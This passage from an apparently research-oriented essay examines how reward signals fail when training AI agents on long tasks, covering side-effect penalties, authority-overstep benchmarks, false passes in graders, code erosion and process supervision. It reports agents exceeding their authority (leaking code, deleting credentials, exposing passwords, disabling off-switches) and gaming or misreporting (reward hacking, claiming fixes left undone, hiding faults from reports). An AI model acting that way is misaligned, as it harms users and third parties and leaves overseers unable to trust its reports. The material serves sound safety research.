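- **What would have happened if the agent had never acted.** This removes the reason to interfere with the customer, but creates a reason to undo good work. An agent earned its reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put the vase back so that it would break as it would have done anyway.
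- **What would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action.** This avoids both problems, but it misses damage that takes time to appear unless the agent also simulates the following steps.

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces reachable states with achievable goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of extra reward functions R_i, which it does not pursue but must stay able to pursue. Their reward is

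R(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could go on to earn under R_i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose there are two extra goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and switching off the old system lowers one of them to 4. The ratio is 6/20, or 0.3. With λ at 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the deduction is 0.2, ten times what the agent loses by looking for forgotten connections.

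The method was tested in five small grid worlds where the agent could, for example, wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person or disable its own off-switch. The extra reward functions were random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects that nobody had described to the agent. The basic version failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead.

The method doesn't need the delivery firm to complain, but it needs a model of the world that includes the firm, so it doesn't solve partial observability. Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between every pair of states and used a perfect simulator for the baseline. They wrote that the exact measure is not practical beyond grid worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) similarly points out that advanced agents work in settings that no one can fully observe.

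Even a perfect model might not protect the firm, because both measures track what the agent itself could still do. An agent with access to the customer records could restore the connection or send the addresses itself, so cutting the connection barely reduces its options, but the firm's staff can do neither. Measuring the penalty against doing nothing may cause problems too. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash, so the penalty ignores coffee spilled in the car. Doing nothing is also a disaster halfway through a migration, with some customers in each system, and many careless steps would look good by comparison.

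Researchers have since adapted the idea to language models. *LCO* (2026) describes an agent's task as earning a proxy reward minus a cost for side effects at each step. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the extra goals with scores from other models that watch the agent, and penalised actions that changed those scores. In a text-based game, the share of ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% when they set a target of 10%. After each action, the method adjusts the weight of the penalty:

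λ_new = λ + η · (ℓ − α)

The loss ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if not, α is the target rate, and η is the step size. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate of harm stays at or below the target even if losses arrive late, as long as the delay has a limit. The proof doesn't cover losses that never arrive. The method would record such a loss as 0 and lower λ by ηα, so the agent would become slightly less cautious each time it did harm that nobody saw.

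A penalty for harming a third party can work when the developer can observe that party. In the experiments of *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could do each other favours, some of which damaged the work of an absent team. Among favours designed as traps, a penalty for such damage reduced the share that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours the agents agreed to from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the gain came from helping less. An automatic check that alerted the agents to errors they had caused downstream seemed to work better, because they could keep helping, but more safely. Both remedies relied on the experimenters knowing what had happened to the absent team.

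### How often agents exceed their authority

Nobody can count unseen side effects directly, but researchers can build test environments that record everything an agent does and count how often it does something its principal didn't authorise. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) uses a benchmark of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents overstepping. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that the instruction doesn't authorise. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. In the run the paper describes, the agent posted sensitive code on the forum from the user's account, then reported the correct fix.

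They ran every task with four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, for 6,864 runs in all. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall.

The results matter for training because completing the task was a poor indicator of whether an agent had stayed within its authority. Of the 6,327 runs that completed the task, 1,209 (19.1%) included an unauthorised action, and a reward based only on completion would have given them full credit. Across the 24 combinations, completion rates and overstepping rates were uncorrelated.

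An evaluator who looked only for damage would miss many unauthorised actions. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the unauthorised action caused direct harm to safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ordinary pressures led agents to overstep more often than malicious instructions planted in the environment did (23.5% versus 17.6%).

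These figures don't measure how often agents overstep in everyday use. Each task is based on a case where an agent had already gone wrong, or on a variation of one, and tempts the agent to make the same mistake. The tasks also have a five-minute limit, and Zhang and colleagues leave the effect of longer tasks to later work. If a three-week migration contained ten such temptations, each with an independent 19.2% risk, the agent would overstep at least once in 88% of migrations. But the risks may well not be independent, and an agent might become more or less careful as the work goes on.

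Two studies of coding agents found similar rates. *SNARE* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in 19.51% of runs on harmless requests, again in scenarios designed to provoke them. When asked to migrate an old database to a new format, all four agents tested exposed the live system's passwords. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to tidy a folder that contained the only copy of a company's live credentials. Three of four agents deleted that file along with the rubbish. The check for the requested clean-up still passed because the rubbish was gone.

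Qu and colleagues also found that the agent Claude Code never overstepped in their paired scenarios when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, compared with 17.1% of the time without that statement. The statement is worth adding, but it can only protect things the principal remembers to mention, and the shop's owner had forgotten that the delivery firm's connection existed.

By contrast, *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) found no scope violations in 64 runs. The agents fixed small faults in a program of about 600 lines, typically in under a minute, and none changed a file outside the expected set, whether it had a formal contract or a well-written request. If we treat the runs as independent, this result is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 4.6%. The findings most likely differ from those of Zhang and colleagues because Schmalbach's tasks were clear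 and gave the agents little reason to stray. A long project will probably include some tasks like Schmalbach's and some like Zhang and colleagues'.

### What logs and required reports reveal

The principal could arguably see many of these side effects, because an agent acts through software that can record every command it runs, every file it opens and every message it sends. The principal can also require a report of what the agent changed and what might have gone wrong. If the log is too long for a person to read, other models can read it.

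For effects inside the principal's own systems, this reply is largely right. Schmalbach compared ordinary requests with contracts that listed the evidence the agent had to provide. With the contracts, the share of reports that listed each changed file with a reason rose from 7% to 93%, and the share that stated known limitations rose from 0% to 80%. None of the 60 runs in that comparison produced a section on remaining risks, but all four further runs with a fixed template that required one did. The agents left out useful information until someone asked for it. If the shop's agent looked for a list of connected systems, couldn't find one and carried on, a sentence about the missing list might be the owner's only warning that something could still be connected.

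The contracts increased token use by 13% and running time by 38%, which is a small overhead for a half-minute task. They didn't make the work more correct, because every run had already passed its hidden tests. On longer projects, a developer who rewards thorough reports also has to watch for overjustification, where the agent spends days documenting its work instead of doing it.

The log has to be complete as well. Qu and colleagues recorded their agents through two channels, because a record of shell commands leaves out files an agent reads or edits with its built-in tools. They point out that the verdict can't account for any action the observer doesn't record. Labels on tools are a weaker safeguard. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools lets developers mark a tool as destructive, but the label is only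 advisory.

A log shows what the agent did. To learn what that did to somebody else, the evaluator needs information from outside the log, as the shop's migration illustrates:

| Effect of the migration | Agent's log | Required report | Where the missing evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the only backup | Shows the deletion | Probably mentions it, if the report must list changed files | Nowhere else needed |
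| Opens staff salary files it didn't need | Shows it only if the log covers file reads | May leave it out, since no file changed | The file server's own records |
| Cuts the delivery firm's connection | Shows that the old system was switched off | Mentions it only if the agent knew of the connection | The old system's login records, or the firm |
| Adds an hour of typing to each evening at the firm | Shows nothing | Can't include it | Only the firm |
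| Sends customers a confusing notice about new account numbers | Shows the notice | Says that it was sent | The customers who wasted time on it |

The owner can partly address the problem in the third row. The delivery firm logged in every night, so the old system probably has a record of it, and an agent could search for such logins. The evaluator can then check the agent's log for that search and reward it, without learning what would have happened to the firm. But someone has to think of the search first, and the agent has to do it before switching off the old system, because once it is off, it no longer records the firm's failed attempts to connect.

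Asking the principal has a similar limit, since the shop's owner would have said yes if asked whether it was safe to switch off the old system. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. But part of that gap may come from the kinds of task on which agents choose to ask, and the simulated user was always available and always refused unauthorised actions.

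Reports become less reliable if they affect the agent's reward. Suppose an agent that admits to breaking a connection loses 0.3. If it leaves this out, it loses P when someone finds out, which happens with probability d. Honesty then earns more only if

d · P > 0.3

For a deleted backup, a program can compare the files before and after the migration, so d is close to 1 and a small penalty is enough. For the delivery firm, d might be one in a thousand, and P would have to be above 300. The developer could stop deducting for faults the agent admits, but then training would do little to discourage those faults. Agents trained this way would have the strongest reason to leave something out when only an outsider could contradict them. Schmalbach's experiment can't show whether this happens, because nobody was training the agents on their reports.

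To learn how an agent's work affects third parties, someone has to ask them. A developer could include an invented delivery firm in the practice migrations and lower the agent's score for any extra work the firm has to do, much as *The Helpful Agent Problem* did with the absent team. That should teach an agent to look for forgotten connections, and perhaps to be careful with other people's arrangements in general. But the training would cover only the kinds of outsider the developer thought to include.

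In real use, a company could give outsiders an address for complaints about its agents. This would help people who know that an agent caused their problem, but not the delivery firm's staff, who blame themselves. If they did complain, the message would go to the owner, who pays nothing for their extra hour each evening and might decide, reasonably or not, that the migration had gone well. Lang and colleagues define G as the value of the result to the evaluator, so even the feedback of an evaluator who saw everything would reflect the firm's loss only as far as the evaluator cared about it.

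## What end-of-task checks miss

An *end-of-task check* is the test, rubric or human review that turns finished work into a score. Training can't correct a fault that this check misses. The April check misses both the tangled conversion code and the wrong tax field, although they are in the finished work. The delivery firm's extra typing happens outside the new system, so nobody could find it by inspecting the agent's work.

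### Four kinds of check and two kinds of error

A hidden test is a program that the agent can't see. It runs the finished work and compares the output with what the test's author expected. The April comparison of customers and balances could serve as one. Such a test takes almost no effort to repeat and normally gives the same result every time, but it covers only the behaviour its author thought to specify.

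A rubric is a list of separate statements about the work, such as "the agent told the owner which records it could not convert". It can cover qualities that no program measures, but its author has to think of them in advance. Developers often use a model judge to decide whether each statement is true. This is a language model that reads the work and sometimes the record of how the agent did it. In expert review, a person who knows the field reads the work and decides whether to accept it. An expert can notice a fault that nobody listed beforehand, but the review may take hours, while a test takes seconds, and another expert may disagree.

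Any of these checks can accept bad work (a *false pass*) or reject good work (a *false failure*). A stricter check usually produces fewer false passes but more false failures. If the April test required every address to match the old one character for character, it would catch more copying errors, but it would also fail an agent that had sensibly corrected a misspelt street name.

### What each error teaches

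Suppose that out of 100 practice migrations, 40 are good and pass the end-of-task check, 20 are bad but pass, and 40 are bad and fail. Training then reinforces bad migrations in a third of the 60 rewarded attempts. Under GRPO, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so every action in those 60 attempts gets an advantage of +0.82, whether the migration was good or bad.

In general,

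bad share of rewarded attempts = (1 − g) · b / (g · a + (1 − g) · b)

where g is the share of attempts that are good, a is the chance that a good attempt passes, and b is the chance that a bad one does. In the example, g is 0.4, a is 1 and b is one third. On a harder task where only 10% of attempts are good, the same check would reward three bad attempts for every good one. At 1%, it would reward 33. The check is no less accurate than before, but there are many more bad attempts that might slip through. This is a particular problem for long tasks, because agents complete fewer of them.

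As with sorting emails, a checker's consistent mistakes do more harm than its random ones. If the check passes a random third of the bad attempts, those attempts earn an average reward of 0.33, so training still favours good work. But if it always passes one kind of bad work, such as a tangled converter, that work earns as much as good work.

Suppose the developer trains the model to imitate the attempts that passed. If the model imitates them perfectly, its pass rate rises from 60% to 100%, but its share of good work rises only from 40% to 67%. The model has improved, but its pass rate now overstates its share of good work by 33 points instead of 20.

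False failures do a different kind of harm: they teach an agent to guess what test authors prefer. If ten of the 40 good migrations fail because a test requires a column name that the instructions never mentioned, training discourages those ten as strongly as it discourages attempts that lost half the customers.

Agents may also look for ways to pass. METR reported in August 2026 that long-running agents had tried to find out how they were being scored. Snorkel AI removed five tasks from the scores on one benchmark after it detected reward hacking, such as copying a fix from a newer release of the same software, according to its *agentic Coding LEADERBOARDS*.

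### Whether maintainers would accept the code

In a March 2026 study, METR directly measured false passes on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source software with an automated grader built from tests. METR wanted to know whether the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to include, would accept code that the grader passed.

Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written changes, and the study covered 95 of the 500 problems. The changes came from five models: GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and three versions of Claude Sonnet. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each change or asked for revisions. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. It asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

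Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the automated grader's pass rate was still 24 percentage points higher on average than the maintainers' acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

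METR concluded that maintainers would not accept roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. If a developer had used those tests as the reward, about half of the rewarded attempts would have fallen short of the maintainers' standard, compared with a third in the example above.

The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes had more serious faults: they solved the problem but broke something else, or didn't properly solve it at all. Newer models improved unevenly. Many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more basic faults among those that passed. Acceptance barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but many changes that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially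 worse than the Anthropic models'.

The choice of check also changes the estimated time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes using the automated grader and 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions. METR considers this large difference reliable, but not its estimates of how fast either figure is growing.

METR gave each model only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. It therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. This caveat matters less for training on one-shot attempts, where the reward also depends on the agent's unrevised work. The age of the models matters more, because the study included none later than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and current models might do much better. The maintainers also lacked their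 usual automated tools and might have recognised some of the human-written changes.

The tasks were also short, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average. Human solutions in a 2025 METR study averaged over 500 lines, but that study covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. The 2026 study is therefore better evidence that false passes are common than of their rate in long projects.

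### Tests that reject valid work

METR also checked whether the grader had rejected valid work. Maintainers reviewed 31 rejected changes, covering 27 problems, and found valid work for only one of the 27. That is reassuring, but the sample was small and METR did not choose it at random.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, is much less reassuring and estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The benchmark covers longer and more realistic programming work, and OpenAI had previously recommended it. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them, with a researcher making the final decision, and five experienced engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while the engineers judged 249 to be broken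 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

Many of the faults cause false failures. Some tests require implementation details that the instructions don't mention, while others require features that an agent could not reasonably have inferred. According to OpenAI, this happens because the tests came from real software projects, where developers wrote them to confirm one particular change. A person on the project could have asked a colleague what was wanted, but the agent sees only the written request. In other tasks, the instructions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

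The audit also found false passes. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common label was that the tests covered too little of the requested feature. The agents and the researcher reported this fault in only 4.1%, so AI-assisted audits may miss some gaps in tests.

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI considers 30% of the tasks broken, so at least ten points of the best score must have come from those tasks. Some of those passes probably came from weak tests. In others, the model may have correctly guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original solution from its training data. A rising score can therefore reflect both real progress and a better fit to a faulty check.

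OpenAI's figures don't necessarily contradict METR's. METR counted valid solutions that the grader had rejected, while OpenAI counted flawed tasks, and a flawed task may still accept many valid solutions. The benchmarks also differ, since human reviewers had already screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that rejected valid fixes. Even so, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found material problems in 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it examined in a February 2026 audit.

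### Checking more than whether the code works

Several benchmarks from 2026 cover more of what a maintainer would care about. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 60 deliberately vague tasks, such as making a program faster or moving data safely. Senior engineers wrote the tasks and a hidden rubric for each, with 1,287 criteria in all. An agent passes only if it meets every criterion the engineers marked as essential. Of the 374 essential criteria, 54% concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent checked its work, noticed a risk or truthfully reported what it did.

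In one task, a user of a charity app asked for a way to split donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, and all 267 of its tests passed. But the app already had the feature, and the agent had come across the code for it. It should have pointed this out and asked what the user needed. In another task, the same model repaired more of a faulty dataset than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but failed because it reported that it had fixed the problem when it knew that some faults remained.

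On the leaderboard of 13 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46.1%. GPT-6 Astra passed 31.1%, and 13 of the 19 models passed less than 19%. The scores probably understate how well the models do on everyday work, because the engineers built each task around a point where a leading model had failed.

A model judge reads the agent's record, inspects and runs its code, and treats test results as evidence. Heiner and colleagues compared three such judges with a software engineer on 293 verdicts. The judges agreed with the engineer 85–86% of the time, about as often as a second engineer did (85%). The comparison covered only five tasks and did not include the model that produces the published scores. Whenever the three judges were unanimous, the engineers saw their verdict before deciding, which may have raised the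 agreement.

The 85% agreement rate is for individual criteria, and a task has about six essential criteria on average. If each verdict independently had a 15% chance of differing from the engineer's, all six would match in only 38% of attempts. Real disagreements probably cluster on a few difficult criteria, and many would not change the overall result. Still, when one missed criterion fails the whole attempt, each criterion added to the rubric adds another chance of a false failure.

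Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, so tests of behaviour alone can't show whether it was done well. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) therefore combined tests with rubrics that cover, for example, whether the agent removed duplicated code and deleted the old version. On tests alone, every model compared would have passed 60–80% of the refactoring tasks. Pass rates on the rubrics were roughly 15 to 40 points lower.

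The researchers also had agents write tests, then replaced the code under test with a stub that did nothing, to see whether the tests would fail. In one case, GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes incoming email. It chose a scenario where all the messages were already marked as read, so the correct result was to do nothing. Its test passed on both the working function and the stub. If an agent writes the tests for its own work, passing all of them may be very weak evidence that the work is correct.

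Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, graded how agents respond to a user over a whole session. They rebuilt 109 tasks from real sessions, with a language model playing the user and revealing or correcting requirements as the work went on. A separate judge scored the final code against a rubric. They also measured how much correcting the agent needed:

user correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges

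The finished records might look the same even if the shop's owner had to catch and explain every mistake, and so did much of the work. A nudge implies doubt without saying that something is wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate (63%) and the lowest correction score (1.38), while MiniMax-2.7 had the lowest success rate (40%) and the highest correction score (2.17).

The original solutions from those sessions met the passing threshold only about 78% of the time, which shows that rubrics also produce false failures. About 35% of the goals they missed concerned the process, such as finding the cause of a fault before editing the code. A reader can't tell from the finished code whether its author did that.

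Vrdoljak and colleagues tested the graders for their benchmark of 100 large code changes. Each grader had to give the author's solution full marks and the untouched code zero. For 35 tasks, it also had to accept a different valid solution, to guard against false failures. For 30 tasks, it had to reject a deliberate cheat, such as a patch that edits the tests.

Their scoring rule gives partial credit but limits what an agent can earn if it misses something essential:

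r = 0, if the work fails a gate

r = min(Σ wᵢcᵢ, κ), if it passes the gates but fails a blocker

r = Σ wᵢcᵢ, otherwise

Here cᵢ is the score on criterion i and wᵢ is its weight. A *gate* is a condition, such as leaving the project's own tests alone, and failing one reduces the score to zero. A *blocker* is an essential requirement, and failing one caps the score at κ, for example 0.6. For the shop, keeping the only backup might be a gate and getting the tax status right a blocker. A migration that would otherwise score 0.9 but got the tax status wrong would then get 0.6. Among 3,495 runs, blockers lowered 7.8% of scores and gates reduced 2.3% to zero.

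Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a harsher rule, under which work that fails any blocker scores zero. At the benchmark's launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. In training, a zero avoids rewarding unacceptable work. But GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all score zero, whereas partial credit below the cap can still distinguish a near miss from a poor attempt.

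| Benchmark | What it grades besides working code | Leading scores |
|---|---|---|
| sudo L7 | Judgement, checking and truthful reporting | Claude Fable 5.2: 52.2%; Claude Sonnet 5.5: 50.6% |
| SWE Atlas | Answers about code, quality of tests, maintainability | GPT-5.4: 43.5%; Claude Opus 4.7: 41.9% |
| SWE-Together | Requirements added along the way; corrections needed | Claude Opus 4.8: 63%; GPT-5.5: 58% |
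| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Conditions that a maintainer would insist on | Claude Opus 5.5: 67.3%; GPT-6 Astra: 63.7% |

The scores are not comparable across rows. The ExpertCrowd-SWE scores are averages that include partial credit, and Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in only 26.6% of its runs. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in the SWE Atlas and SWE-Together results.

### Making the agent live with its own code

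Even an expert may struggle to judge how much the tangled conversion code matters, because that depends on what somebody needs to do with it later. A developer can find out by setting the next task and seeing how much the code affects it.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each with three to eight rounds, for 196 rounds in total. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching Python code. It must then add support for two more programming languages, a new kind of search, automatic corrections and, finally, three more languages. In each round, the agent gets the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. If it built assumptions about Python into the whole program in the first round, it has to rewrite much of the program in the second.

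One of their measures, *erosion*, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions:

m(f) = CC(f) · √lines(f)

erosion = (sum of m(f) over functions with CC above 10) / (sum of m(f) over all functions)

CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. For example, a 100-line function with a CC of 20 has an m of 200. If the rest of the program is ten nine-line functions, each with a CC of 3, their m values total 90, and erosion is 200/290, or 0.69. A second measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy.

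Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Over eight rounds, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding near-identical branches to one program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. The share of attempts that passed the current round's core tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects maintained by people. Average erosion was 0.34, against 0.68 for the agents' code, and it rose over time in 53% of the projects. People's code also deteriorates, but less often and more slowly than the agents' code. The difference in speed is only a rough estimate, because one round of the benchmark and one step in a project's history don't involve the same amount of work.

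Instructions improved the starting quality more than they slowed the decline. Telling three GPT models to avoid a list of bad habits lowered erosion by 34% to 58%, but quality usually still worsened from round to round. The share of rounds that passed every test also fell by 2.4 percentage points on average. The instructions may have shifted the models' effort from correctness to tidiness.

Newer models have made little difference to the strictest score, which requires the agent to pass all tests from the current and earlier rounds. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra scores 16.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 14.3%, compared with 14.8% for the older GPT-5.5. Erosion was 0.56 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.70 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the core tests in 74% of rounds, so most of its failures were on less central requirements or broke features that had worked before.

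*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies regressions, in which a code change breaks something that used to work. Agents start from real projects and have up to 20 rounds to reproduce changes that took human developers an average of 233 days. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second changes the code. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions throughout a task less than 25% of the time, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so more than half the time.

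To reward agents whose code stays easy to change, they give later rounds more weight:

score = Σ γⁱ · a(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ

Here a(cᵢ) is roughly how much of the required improvement the code has achieved by round i, and γ is at least 1. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in each of three rounds, while another scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 as its earlier shortcuts cause problems. Both average 0.6, but when γ is 2, the formula gives the first agent 0.6 and the second 0.47.

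Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happens because agents finish the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error. In successful solutions, 15 models scored better than the human developers on a measure of surface conventions such as naming and line length, but all 20 scored worse on an index of maintainability.

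It is less clear that untidy code harms later work. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports an audit of more than 3,000 rounds of development, in which agents' reuse of their own earlier code fell from 83.9% to 69.1%. By the fifth round, half of the projects contained features that the agent had written again from scratch, yet pass rates had barely changed. The duplication may eventually cause trouble or may be mostly harmless.

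SlopCodeBench's falling pass rates combine the effect of the existing code with the difficulty of the next task. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) tries to separate the two by measuring how much earlier agents' changes affected what later agents could achieve. It found no detectable harm when the earlier code passed its tests, and none of the code properties it examined predicted trouble. Most of the harm came from failures already in the code. Later agents almost never repaired these failures, and the harm grew as the work continued.

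On that evidence, a developer with limited time should check whether an agent has broken working features first, and penalise long functions second. Quality still matters if people have to read the code, which is presumably one reason METR's maintainers rejected some of it. A later agent might easily add the shop's second branch to the tangled converter, but a human engineer might need a week just to understand how the converter works.

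Follow-up tasks can also bring some delayed consequences into training. After each practice migration, a developer could immediately have another agent add a second branch, then include the result in the first agent's score. This would show in April whether the code is hard to extend, before the shop expands. It would also make each episode longer, and the score would depend partly on how well the second agent worked. The developer would still have to choose follow-up tasks that expose the right faults. Adding a branch would reveal the tax error only if the new branch invoiced a charity and someone checked the tax.

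## Approving plans instead of waiting for results

Adding a second branch straight after the migration exposes some faults early, but the developer still has to wait for something to go wrong. The developer can also judge each step by its probable consequences. An *overseer*, either a person or another model, assesses whether the agent's decision to switch off the old system is sensible. That assessment becomes the reward for the step, months before anyone knows the result.

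Christiano sees no real alternative to relying on predictions when results are very distant. Someone who cares only about human happiness might want an agent to advance basic science that will one day improve cancer treatment, but nobody can train an agent on episodes that last 40 years. The reward therefore has to include the overseer's expectations, which means predicting what an action will lead to and judging how good that would be. If the agent makes this prediction, the developer has to trust the agent's idea of a good result. If the overseer makes it, the overseer's foresight limits what the agent can learn.

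The overseer's prediction can be quite rough. Sending the trial invoice loses the agent 0.02 in time and saves 0.5 in December. An overseer who has seen tax settings go wrong elsewhere might add 0.2 for sending one. That is less than half of the invoice's later benefit but more than the 0.02 lost, so training strengthens the habit in April.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

Researchers first compared process supervision with outcome rewards on mathematics problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that the two led to similar numbers of wrong answers, and that scoring only the answers took less labelling. Feedback on steps made more difference to whether the reasoning was correct. They improved on the previous best results, cutting wrong answers from 16.8% to 12.7% and faulty reasoning behind right answers from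 14.0% to 3.4%. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and trained models to pick the best of many attempted solutions. A model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained only on final answers.

In mathematics, a checker can usually tell whether a step is valid without knowing where the solution is going, but few steps in a migration can be judged that way. Copying the customer table to a spare server does nothing for the shop by itself, and an overseer who rates it highly is rating how much safer it makes the later steps. Such ratings cause problems if training adds them up.

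### When the means pays better than the end

Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often, but if she only wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that an agent can go badly wrong when its reward mixes up these two reasons.

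Their example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches the means, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay, or move to the goal, which pays M and sends it back to the common state. Let ε be 1% and M be 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, so an agent that always moves on earns

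(−1 + 100) / 102 = 0.97 per step

An agent that stays at the means earns −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

Suppose the overseer rates the means 5 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal. This is only a twentieth of the goal's reward of 100, but the agent earns 5 per step by staying at the means and (5 + 100)/102, or about 1.03, per step by moving on. An agent that maximises its total reward will therefore stay at the means forever.

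The mistake can be larger. The full *value* of a state counts everything that follows from it, measured against the average reward. If the common state counts as 0, the means has a value of 97.06 and the goal 99.03. An overseer who rates each state by its value makes staying look about fifty times as good as moving on:

| Average per step | Always move on | Stay at the means |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.97 | −1 |
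| Means rated at 5 | 1.03 | 5 |
| Every state rated by its value | 1.92 | 97.06 |

The case in the last row can easily arise from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and choose based on what they expect to happen afterward, a standard method of learning rewards from their choices recovers each state's value instead of its reward (up to a constant that makes no difference). With ε at 1%, the agent then stays at the means whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.01.

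They also prove that a slight confusion is enough. Write the learned reward as a mixture:

learned reward = (1 − β) · true reward + β · value

For any fixed β above zero, the agent ends up with the worst result if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach. Not every such mistake is disastrous, though. If M is 20, ε is 1/15 and the overseer rates the means at 1, moving on earns 21/17, or about 1.24, per step, compared with 1 for staying. The danger is greatest when the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can remain at the means indefinitely.

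A tested backup is one such means. The shop's overseer is right to rate one highly, but an agent rewarded for the sum of its ratings could spend three weeks testing backups and never switch to the new system. Similarly, in a boat-racing game that OpenAI researchers described in 2016, the agent kept circling and hitting the same targets for points and did not finish the race.

One way to avoid the problem is to change how the ratings are combined. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method for mathematics called PURE, which bases credit on the lowest step score instead of the sum. A solution with steps rated 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 then gains no credit from adding ten easy steps rated 0.9.

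### Counting each judgement once

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, go further and don't combine the steps at all. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, meaning that the training is short-sighted but the overseer's judgement looks ahead. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and all later ones:

credit_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

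MONA credits it with its own reward and the overseer's approval:

credit_t = r_t + approval_t

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. To apply the rule, the developer runs an attempt as usual, splits the record into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and updates the policy as if each step were a complete episode. If the migration passes its check in April, only the last action gets credit.

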